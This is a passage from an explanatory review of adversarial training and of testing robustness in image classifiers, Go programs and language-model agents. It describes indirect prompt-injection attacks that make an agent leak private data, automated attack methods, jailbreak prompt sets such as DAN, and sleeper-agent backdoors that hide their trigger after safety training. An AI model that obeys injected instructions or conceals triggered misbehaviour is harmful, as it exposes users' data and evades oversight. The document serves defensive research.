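Adversarial training during fine-tuning can fail when the original network isn't robust, as is the case for most publicly available models. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that even small adversarial changes can slow learning of the new task at the start and leave the final model worse at it. On difficult tasks or with large changes, the model may barely learn at all. The paper proposes Epsilon-Scheduling, which raises the cap on the size of the changes on a schedule during training. This improved average performance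 over a range of caps in tests with six pretrained models and five datasets. The method resembles the gradual increase in augmentation that rescued DeiT-S. In both cases, the network seems to need time to learn the task before training becomes harder.

### Architecture compared with data, size and attack strength

The table below compares the effect of architecture with that of other changes. The rows come from different datasets and attacks, so they show only roughly how large each effect is.

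| Change | Network | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 images only → 90% synthetic images | ViT-B/2 | 56.85% → 73.77% |
| Testing with 5-step PGD → AutoAttack | ResNet-50 with ReLU | 38.70% → 26.41% |
| ReLU → GELU | ResNet-50 | 26.41% → 35.51% |
| 2,000 → 10,000 epochs | ViT-L/2 | 72.17% → 74.94% |
| 36 million → 267 million parameters | WideResNet | 61.51% → 63.74% |
| Convolutional → transformer, ImageNet | ResNet-50 with GELU → DeiT-S | 35.51% → 35.50% |
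| Convolutional → transformer, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 → ViT-B/2 | 70.69% → 71.31% |

When each network has a suitable training recipe and enough data, choosing a transformer over a convolutional network changes accuracy under the training attack by less than a point. Extra data can add 17 points, and a weak test can overstate robustness by 12 points. The activation function is the only architectural detail with a comparable effect, which occurs in both kinds of network.

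Architecture seems to matter more when data is scarce or the attack is unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues trained networks on only CIFAR-10's own images with the same recipe, and found that accuracy differed by up to 18 points under AutoAttack and 25 points under all attacks combined. Convolutional networks led under AutoAttack in those tests, but that lead disappeared once Wu and colleagues gave transformers 50 million more images. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues ran $\ell_1$ attacks on networks trained with a per-pixel cap, so it isn't clear whether the transformers' advantage under unfamiliar attacks would remain with better recipes and more data.

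## What happens when language-model agents are trained on generated attacks?

Training on generated attacks makes language-model agents harder to hijack, but testing them with stored attacks can overstate the improvement as badly as it does for classifiers. When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5, attacks built against the previous model succeeded 18% of the time, while the best new attack in one scenario succeeded 94.6% of the time. In 2026, developers reported much lower attack success rates, though some of their tests used the same attacker that supplied the training examples.

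### Instructions hidden in data

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email or edit a calendar. Tool output enters the same stream of text as the user's request, and current models don't always distinguish instructions from data. Someone who can put text where the agent will read it may therefore be able to give it instructions, which is called indirect prompt injection. For example, if a user asks for a summary of their latest email, text in that email could get the agent to forward private messages to a stranger.

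The attacker's limits differ from those for images. Nothing caps the size of the change, because the attacker writes the whole email. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker can't alter the user's request and doesn't know the private data in advance. They therefore need one text that works across many conversations:

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{d,\,u}\Big[\mathcal{A}\big(M(u, d, x_{\text{adv}}),\, d\big)\Big]$$

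Here $M$ is the model, $u$ is the user's side of the conversation and $d$ is the private data. $\mathcal{A}$ is 1 if the model makes a tool call that sends $d$ to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate here is the average of $\mathcal{A}$ over test conversations that the attacker did not use when writing the text.

### How Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5

Shi and colleagues first ran three automated attacks on a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defence against injection. In Actor-Critic, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that the target will make the harmful tool call. Beam Search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that raise that probability. TAP uses only the target's responses and refines the injections that bring the target closest to the harmful call. In each of twelve settings, at least one of the three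 attacks found an injection that worked in more than 70% of test conversations, and a highly successful injection cost less than $10 to create.

They then built the training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

1. They generated varied conversations, with many different tools, histories and kinds of private data.
2. They ran the three attacks and gave the successful injections to a language model as examples. It wrote thousands more, in different styles and for different scenarios.
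3. For each injection that worked, they added a warning to the prompt and had the model answer again. A separate model checked each answer, and they kept only those that carried out the user's request and ignored the injection.

Fine-tuning on these examples is a form of offline adversarial training. Using the model's own answers as corrections kept its output close to normal, which reduced the risk of making the model worse at other tasks. Shi and colleagues combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and needs no corrected answers.

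They also kept the tools, conversations and private data for testing separate from those for training. Of the two tools in the published results, email was in the training data and the calendar was not.

### Stored and fresh attacks on Gemini 2.5

The stored test had 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The prompts involved five tools, none of which appeared in the adversarial training data. The injections succeeded on 92% of the prompts against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5.

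Shi and colleagues then reran the attacks on Gemini 2.5. Each success rate below is for the best injection an attack found against a given model, and each query count is the number of queries the attack needed to find that injection. The private data was always a passport number.

| Scenario | Attack | Success, Gemini 2.0 | Success, Gemini 2.5 | Queries, Gemini 2.0 | Queries, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
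| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 2,700 | 2,160 |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 540 | 1,560 |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 12,519 | 12,519 |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% | 4,320 | 2,160 |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% | 16,740 | 12,480 |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% | 125,188 | none succeeded |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average drop in percentage points. But an attacker would choose the most effective method. TAP's success rate fell by 46 points in the email scenario but by only 5 in the calendar scenario, and its search needed fewer queries than before in both. Shi and colleagues say that without the fresh attacks they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

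The stored and fresh results aren't fully comparable. The stored test averages over many injections, several tools and three kinds of private data, while the table shows results for only the single best injection, on two tools and one kind of data. Some of the gap between 18% and 94.6% comes from picking the best injection, although a real attacker would do that too.

It is also hard to tell how much of either change came from adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. The 92% would probably have fallen somewhat after any retraining, as Si and colleagues' reseeded BERT models suggest. The table's results for fresh attacks, however, may understate the effect of adversarial training. Shi and colleagues observed that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to hijack, and they think Gemini 2.5's greater capability partly explains why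 TAP and Actor-Critic, which write ordinary language, lost less of their effect than Beam Search. Testing a Gemini 2.5 trained without the attacks would show how much adversarial training contributed, but they report no such test.

Beam Search's 0% success rate in the calendar scenario is weak evidence of robustness, since TAP found an injection there that worked almost every time. Something like gradient masking may be involved. In earlier tests, Shi and colleagues ran the three attacks against Gemini 2.0 with each of eight other defences. In 16 of the 24 combinations, optimising the attack against the defended model worked at least as well as reusing injections built against the undefended one. In the other eight, the reused injections worked better, and Shi and colleagues suspect similar masking there.

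Shi and colleagues conclude that the protection can carry over to new tools, but they used the same attack algorithms for training and testing. They expect some protection against other attacks but say there is no way to quantify it. Their tests also cover only attacks that aim for one extra tool call, and real attackers might chain several.

The training doesn't seem to have made Gemini 2.5 much worse at ordinary tasks. It scored 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, which put it level with other leading models at the time.

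### A warning in the prompt

One of the eight defences was an instruction, placed after the retrieved text, not to reveal the user's private information. It worked far better than adversarial training in the calendar scenario.

| Defence | TAP's success, calendar scenario |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0, no defence | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5, adversarial training only | 94.6% |
| Gemini 2.0, warning only | 10.8% |
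| Gemini 2.5, adversarial training and warning | 6.2% |

The warning has an obvious drawback, because users sometimes want an agent to share private information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning suits their simple test unusually well and would work poorly against more complicated attacks. They recommend combining adversarial training with defences outside the model, such as systems that restrict what an agent can do with untrusted data.

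### A trained attacker

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) replaces fixed search methods with a language model trained to find prompt injections by playing against a varied group of defender models. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, and the defenders earn one when they resist and finish the user's task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks. This training used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs (the training that follows a model's initial training on text). OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6.

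GPT-Red seems to be a strong attacker even outside its training scenarios. OpenAI ran it on a copy of a prompt-injection competition in which people had attacked GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants.

GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of the new model. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

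These attacks are fresh because GPT-Red adjusts them to the model's responses, and the test environments were also new. But the same attacker had supplied the training attacks, so the results don't show how well GPT-5.6 resists an attacker that uses different methods. Low averages can also hide weak points. One type of direct injection found by an early version of GPT-Red worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI says it works less than 10% of the time on Sol, which could still be far above the average of 0.05%. The accompanying technical paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), adds that the attacker has had less training on images and other media, on attacks spread over several messages, and on getting models to break content rules.

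OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further gains from the same approach. GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against Astra. OpenAI also tested both models on 1,810 stored attacks collected by Gray Swan, a company that runs competitions in which people try to make AI systems misbehave. An attacker using these attacks would succeed within 15 attempts 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra.

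Oddly, the stored attacks look more dangerous to Astra than the fresh ones. At 0.21% per attempt, the average chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is at most about 3.2%, well under 8.5%. The scenarios differ, so this doesn't prove that GPT-Red is missing weaknesses in Astra, but it is a reason to doubt that 0.21% is close to the worst case.

OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which try to get harmful help from the model, used attackers that were more independent of training. Half the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. In a separate test, attackers could respond to the model over several messages, and OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models in both tests. The comparison on the fixed set somewhat favours Astra, because OpenAI designed those prompts to beat its earlier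 models.

### Anthropic's stored and adaptive tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on stored attacks and on three tests it calls adaptive. Its general account of training mentions fine-tuning but not generated attacks, so the results show how much the choice of test matters rather than how well adversarial training works.

The stored set has 1,130 Gray Swan attacks, chosen because they transferred well between models. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used an automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario. For web browsing, it used attacks by professional red-teamers, with ten attempts per scenario. The table shows results with extended reasoning turned on and without Anthropic's additional safeguards. The last three columns count the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

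| Model | Stored attacks, success within 15 attempts | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 7 of 14 | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 |

Results on the stored attacks did not predict the browsing results well. Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the stored attacks but failed in more than half of the browsing scenarios, while Sonnet 5 failed in 7% of them. Opus 5 did best on the stored attacks but came third in coding.

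The three adaptive tests also differ in how closely the attacks fit the model being tested. In computer use, Anthropic optimised the attacker on the test scenarios themselves. In coding, it optimised the attacker on an earlier set of models, then transferred it to the newest ones, so that test has some of the weaknesses of a stored set of attacks. If Opus 4.8 was one of the earlier models, this may explain part of Opus 5's improvement over it in coding.

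The success rate per attempt can understate the risk from repeated attacks. Only 0.56% of the coding attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios. A real attacker would rarely get that many attempts without being noticed, and Anthropic calls its threat model deliberately permissive. Adding software outside the model to check incoming text for injections cut the number of compromised coding scenarios to 4. A stronger combination of safeguards, which also blocks dangerous actions, cut the number of compromised browsing scenarios to zero.

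Anthropic's and OpenAI's results on Gray Swan attacks can't be compared directly because the companies used different selections of attacks. For example, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's test and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Anthropic also tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards.

Anthropic explains why it doesn't rely on stored attacks alone by citing an October 2025 study, in which Nasr and colleagues found that stronger adaptive attacks could bypass published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

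### Model size

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares models of different sizes, from several families, on text classification tasks. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust to attacks. With adversarial training, larger models learned more from each example, but each example takes more computation to process in a larger model, so they needed more computation overall to reach the same robustness.

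The study also compares how much attackers and defenders gain from extra computation. On a spam-detection task with Pythia, a family of open language models, the attacker had the advantage at every model size tested. If a defender increased the computation used for adversarial training by some factor, the attacker could make up for it by increasing their own computation by a smaller factor. For example, if the slope relating the two on logarithmic scales were 0.8 (an invented figure), a defender who used ten times as much computation would force the attacker to use only about six times as much. The study suggests that defenders might gain the advantage in the long run if models and adversarial training both keep growing, but this extrapolates beyond its results.

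Evidence on agents is less systematic. Google DeepMind had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, and Shi and colleagues report that the models' capabilities improved dramatically without a similar improvement in robustness to injection. *GPT-Red* attributes OpenAI's gains to increasing the attacker's search time, the amount of self-play it trains on, and the number of training environments. Because all three increased together, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

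Results for the three versions of GPT-5.6 point in opposite directions depending on the test.

| Version | GPT-Red's indirect injections, success per attempt | Stored Gray Swan attacks, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol (most capable) | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Sol looks slightly weaker than the other two against GPT-Red and clearly stronger against the stored attacks. All three may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack, with Sol generalising better to attacks written by people. This is only a guess, because the two tests use different scenarios and count attempts differently, and capability isn't the same as size.

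### Triggers that the search never finds

Adversarial training can also fail when the attack misses an input that causes bad behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. They then looked for other prompts that caused the misbehaviour and trained the models to behave well on those. The models stopped misbehaving on the prompts that had been found, but the original trigger still worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that covers the experiment, notes that in some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

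This differs from the gap in Gemini's results because a fresh attack might also have missed the problem. If the same search were rerun on the retrained model and missed the trigger again, the model would look safe on both stored and fresh attacks. Hubinger and colleagues could see the failure only because they had planted the trigger.

Researchers disagree about how far the experiment's result applies to ordinary models. Some argue that removing a hidden trigger matters only if something creates one, and the experiment doesn't estimate how often normal training would. Others argue that the experiment tested whether safety training removes such behaviour once it exists, and that a planted trigger is a fair way to test that. An attacker could also plant one on purpose by tampering with the training data. The result is probably less directly relevant to prompt injection, where an attacker usually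 looks for weaknesses by trial and error and doesn't need to know a secret phrase.

One possible remedy is to attack the model's internal representations instead of searching for words. Shi and colleagues describe one such method, latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues published in 2024. It alters the numbers in a model's hidden layers during training and is meant to protect against hidden triggers and new attacks without needing an example of either. Xhonneux and colleagues use a related method that alters the numbers representing the input words, which takes much less computation than searching for actual text. They found that the resulting robustness could carry over to attacks made of real words.

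## Do repeated rounds of attack and retraining give lasting robustness?

Repeated rounds usually protect a model from the attackers it has trained against, and they can make new attacks require more resources. They haven't yet produced a model that withstands every newly trained attacker. After nine rounds in Go, the defended program still lost more than half its games to a new attacker in several settings.

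Each round of the loop has four steps:

1. Attack the current model and collect its failures.
2. Retrain the model on them.
3. Train a new attacker against the retrained model.
4. Measure how often the new attacker succeeds and what it cost to train, then start again.

Online training runs a fast version of this loop within a single training run, and Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 covered roughly one round of the loop. When the attacker is itself a trained model, step 3 is easy to skip. A frozen attacker can still play new games or write new prompts, but its weights no longer change, so it relies on what worked against earlier models. A little more training against the finished defender can let the same attacker beat it, even if the defender looked safe against the frozen version.

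### A favourable case for robustness

In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games, even though amateurs can beat the attacker. Its method, called the cyclic attack, is to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surround and capture the whole ring. A person would capture the small group first, but KataGo doesn't detect the danger.

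Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against it. They expected Go to be a favourable case for defence because the programs are far stronger than people, an attacker has few legal moves each turn, and winning already requires resisting an opponent. Their attackers could run the defended network on any position but couldn't see its weights or gradients.

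The table gives each attacker's win rate at different amounts of search by the defended program, measured in visits (roughly, how many continuations it explores before a move). The attackers always used 600 visits. The last column gives the attacker's training compute, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the defended program's.

| Defence | Attacker | Attacker's win rate | Compute |
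|---|---|---|---|
| None | original cyclic attacker | 97% at 4,096 visits | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | new "gift" attacker | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | new cyclic attacker | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | new cyclic attacker | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds | ninth-round attacker | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
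| Nine rounds | outside attacker, early start | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Nine rounds | outside attacker, late start | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | new cyclic attacker | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo learns by playing against itself. From December 2022, its developer set a small share of these games, at first 0.08%, to begin at hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. A year later, KataGo lost no games to the original attacker.

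Further training produced attackers that did beat KataGo. One used another version of the cyclic attack. Another exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This "gift" attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to 0% over 200 games. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which won 75% of its games. They started from an older attacker and trained it for another 293 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip), less than 1% of the 41,511 used to train KataGo.

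### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence used repeated rounds of attack and retraining. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the retrained KataGo.

KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker in over 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating earlier attackers, probably because their games stayed in its training data. The final version beat all eight attackers from the previous rounds, but the ninth attacker, which no version had trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

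That attacker had trained against every intermediate version, which a real attacker might not be able to do. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more attackers against only the final version. One started from an early copy of the original attacker, saved before it had discovered the cyclic attack, and the other from the finished original. Both won most games at 512 visits and almost none at 4,096. The defence had made high-search play harder to attack, but weaknesses remained there too, since the ninth attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

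The outside attackers might also have improved with more training. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search.

The defence made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play. When both used the same amount of search, the network from before the nine rounds beat the final version in 66% of games.

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took far more compute (5,114 GPU-days) than retraining KataGo (282 GPU-days). The compute used for each attacker doesn't show that attacks became steadily harder to find, partly because the researchers stopped the rounds at different points. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did badly against KataGo at 16 visits or more, but they had probably got stuck, since the ninth attacker later beat those same versions of KataGo.

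### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer to play Go from scratch. They estimate that it plays as well as the best humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

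The transformer had the same weakness. The original cyclic attacker, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Amateurs beat this attacker, so it shouldn't win any games against such a strong program. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

The 467% compute figure makes this attack look more compute-intensive than it was, because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days and most of the attacker's total came from training the original attacker. The further training took about 409 GPU-days.

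The result rules out convolution as the sole cause, though a much deeper transformer or another design might still do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge. At about the same time, other researchers published ResTNet, a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer. It handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable. Those positions came from the original attack, so they don't show how ResTNet would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

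### How long people take to find a failure

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured how hard human attackers had to work to make a system fail, which success rates don't show. Their system adds one sentence to a short story, and a classifier is meant to block any sentence in which a character is injured. The system fails when the classifier lets such a sentence through.

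They attacked and retrained the classifier in three rounds. Contractors wrote the first examples by hand, and the language model GPT-3 then paraphrased them. For the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. The table shows the average time contractors needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Contractors' method | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
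|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Retraining roughly doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier, both by hand and with the tool. But the tool offset most of that gain. Contractors using it broke the retrained classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than the 20 they had needed to break the original by hand.

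The injuries that got past the retrained classifiers also tended to be less severe or only implied, according to a researcher who rated ten examples per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The sample was small and the scale was subjective. Ziegler and colleagues also found more serious failures when they used the tool themselves, partly because they searched differently from the contractors, so the contractors' times don't show how quickly a more skilled attacker could succeed.

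This improvement did not appear on ordinary test data. Of the 100,033 snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of those 2,447.

### Human-written examples over 20 rounds

Researchers have also used repeated attack and retraining to collect training data. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes three rounds in which people wrote examples to fool a model that judges whether one text follows from another. The models became more robust with each round, and the new test sets became harder. Three rounds are too few to show whether the gains would continue.

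Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds on a similar task, using only ten paragraphs to keep it affordable. Crowdworkers wrote statements that did or didn't follow from a paragraph. Some saw no model, some tried to fool a model that never changed, and some tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Workers earned a bonus for each valid example that fooled the model, and other workers checked the labels.

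The share of examples that fooled the retrained model fell over the rounds, while the share that fooled the unchanged model stayed about level. People attacked the current model each time, so the drop suggests that, on those ten paragraphs, the retrained model became more robust to fresh attacks.

The researchers also tested the models on about 1,000 examples that experts had written without trying to fool any model. For the first four rounds, models trained on ordinary data did best. By round 20, the model trained on examples written to fool the model as it was retrained made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people.

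Wallace and colleagues think that a small set of varied, difficult examples is hard to learn from, while a large set covers more of the task. The workers who wrote examples against the changing model used more varied wording, and their sentences became more complex over the rounds. Each of their examples cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

The benefit carried over to a different language model, ALBERT, which scored 85.8% after training on these examples and 83.1% after training on ordinary ones. It didn't carry over to two outside datasets, where all the trained models scored about the same as the model they had started from. Twenty rounds may have covered much of what people could ask about ten paragraphs without making the model more robust in general.

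### Training attackers and defenders together

Human attackers are slow and expensive, so several recent methods train an attacker and a defender together, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) presents Self-RedTeam, which uses one model for both roles. AdvGame, also from 2025, uses separate models. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvGRPO, which trains the attacker alone at first and then alternates between training the attacker and the defender every few steps. The defender earns a reward for resisting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.

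The table compares the three methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using four published prompt sets separate from the trained attackers. One set, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), contains a well-known type of jailbreak. The figures show how often the prompts drew out harmful content, so lower is better. Those for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame come from the AdvGame paper.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
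|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joint training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |

All the methods helped, but by very different amounts. Training against the larger attacker seems to have produced a better defender, although some of the differences are no bigger than the variation between random seeds. It also made the defender more cautious, and its compliance with harmless WildJailbreak requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 99.2% to 88.8%.

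These are stored prompts, so they don't show how the defenders would do against an attacker that kept training after they had stopped.

Bullwinkel and colleagues think AdvGRPO did poorly on DAN because its attacker had settled on a few ways of framing a request. Two techniques meant to keep its output varied didn't solve this. Self-RedTeam had earlier reported a similar collapse when only the attacker was trained, with prompts converging on themes such as disinformation campaigns. Training both roles kept its attacks diverse, but AdvGRPO also trained both, so joint training evidently doesn't guarantee variety.

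*GPT-Red* suggests that the number of defenders matters. In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often fell back on a narrow set of strategies. Adding defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. When OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen models, attacks that beat one model often failed on others.

OpenAI also compared frozen and learning attackers in a smaller experiment. Defenders became most robust to new direct injections when the attacker trained alongside them. Defenders trained against a frozen attacker improved less, even when that attacker could query the defender and revise its attacks. Later versions of the learning attacker were better than earlier ones at breaking almost every version of the defender, so the attacker wasn't just forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones.

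OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of the training. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. It resisted every attack in a stored set that people had written for a 2025 competition, apart from one apparent success that OpenAI judged to be a grading error.

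GPT-Red's low success rate against GPT-5.6 needs similar caution. OpenAI had trained GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5, so it was a frozen attacker facing a new defender. It could query GPT-5.6 and revise its prompts, but the Go attackers could also query the network they were playing. In Go, frozen attackers rarely beat the next version of KataGo, while the ninth attacker won 59% of games against the final version after training against it. The equivalent test for GPT-5.6 would be to train GPT-Red further, this time against GPT-5.6 itself.

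### Fewer failures, or just different ones?

A falling attack success rate could mean that retraining removes failures, makes them harder to find, or replaces them with new ones. Testing the newest attacks on older models helps distinguish these explanations. If retraining created the failures that the newest attacks exploit, the older models should mostly resist those attacks.

Repeated rounds of attack and retraining usually didn't give lasting robustness in the experiments that checked this. Ziegler and colleagues found that examples built against their final classifier worked nearly as well on their earlier classifiers. The ninth Go attacker beat every earlier version of KataGo. Most of the later failures had therefore probably existed all along, and the attackers turned to them once retraining had removed failures that were easier to exploit. The evidence from the gift attack is less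 clear, because the attack worked mainly on recent KataGo networks. However, the developer found that older networks misjudge the same positions, so the attacker may have specialised in the network it trained against.

This is better than the worst case that Charles and colleagues proved for linear classifiers, in which each round can leave the model as fragile as before. But it doesn't show how many failures remain. The effort an attack takes is a more practical measure. Tseng and colleagues define it for Go as the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games without using more search than the defender. Experiments can only put an upper limit on this amount, because someone may find an attack that takes less compute.

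By this measure, the Go results are mixed. Against the final version of KataGo at 256 visits, an outside attacker won over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days of training. The original attacker had taken longer than that to learn to beat the undefended network. Training a successful attacker became clearly harder only at high visit counts, where both outside attackers stalled.

A stronger test would train several attackers from the same starting point against the model from each round and compare how much effort they needed to reach the same success rate. Each round needs several attackers because some of the Go attackers got stuck by chance. The test should also include a second method of attack. If the effort needed rises for both methods, the remaining failures are probably rarer or better hidden. If it rises only for the method used in training, the rounds have mainly taught the model to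 resist that method.

In Go, nine rounds of attack and retraining didn't eliminate even one family of attacks. Every attacker in those rounds, and both outside ones, used some form of the cyclic attack. The versions look similar to a human player, and an amateur who understands one can defend against nearly all of them, but KataGo had to learn each separately. Tseng and colleagues still think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, because each known attack is easy to fix. That would require a much faster way to find new attacks.

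## Which attacks should a retrained model be tested on?

A retrained model should be tested on attacks that use other search methods and make other kinds of changes to the input, as well as a fresh run of the training attack. The fresh run adapts to the new weights, but it keeps the same limits and search method as before, and a real attacker can change both. The tests should also include the old examples, because these sometimes work where a fresh attack fails.

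### Other distance norms

In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained three MNIST networks on PGD examples. The first network's examples could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The second's had an $\ell_2$ limit of 4, enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white. Training for the third alternated between the two limits.

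They tested each network with PGD and with a "second-order" attack of their own. PGD needs a slope to follow, and adversarial training can flatten the loss around an image until the slope almost disappears. The second-order attack averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the image and steps in that direction:

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{d\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t+d, y)\big], \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\Big)$$

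Here $d$ is the random noise and $\sigma$ sets its size.

| Attack | Trained with $\ell_2$ limit | Trained with per-pixel cap | Trained with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| PGD, per-pixel cap | 0.4% | 92.5% | 82.2% |
| Second-order, per-pixel cap | 0.0% | 91.3% | 84.2% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ limit | 97.0% | 92.8% | 73.2% |
| Second-order, $\ell_2$ limit | 96.6% | 0.0% | 18.3% |

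The network trained with a per-pixel cap looks robust in three of the four tests. Changing only the norm or only the search revealed no weakness, but changing both reduced its accuracy to zero. The failure of the $\ell_2$-trained network is less surprising, because moving all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of 8.4, more than twice what it had trained on.

An $\ell_2$ limit of 4 is large, but the second-order attack still reduced accuracy to 41% with a limit of 2. Li and colleagues did not see similar results on CIFAR-10, so the complete collapse in accuracy may be specific to MNIST.

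### Training on several kinds of attack

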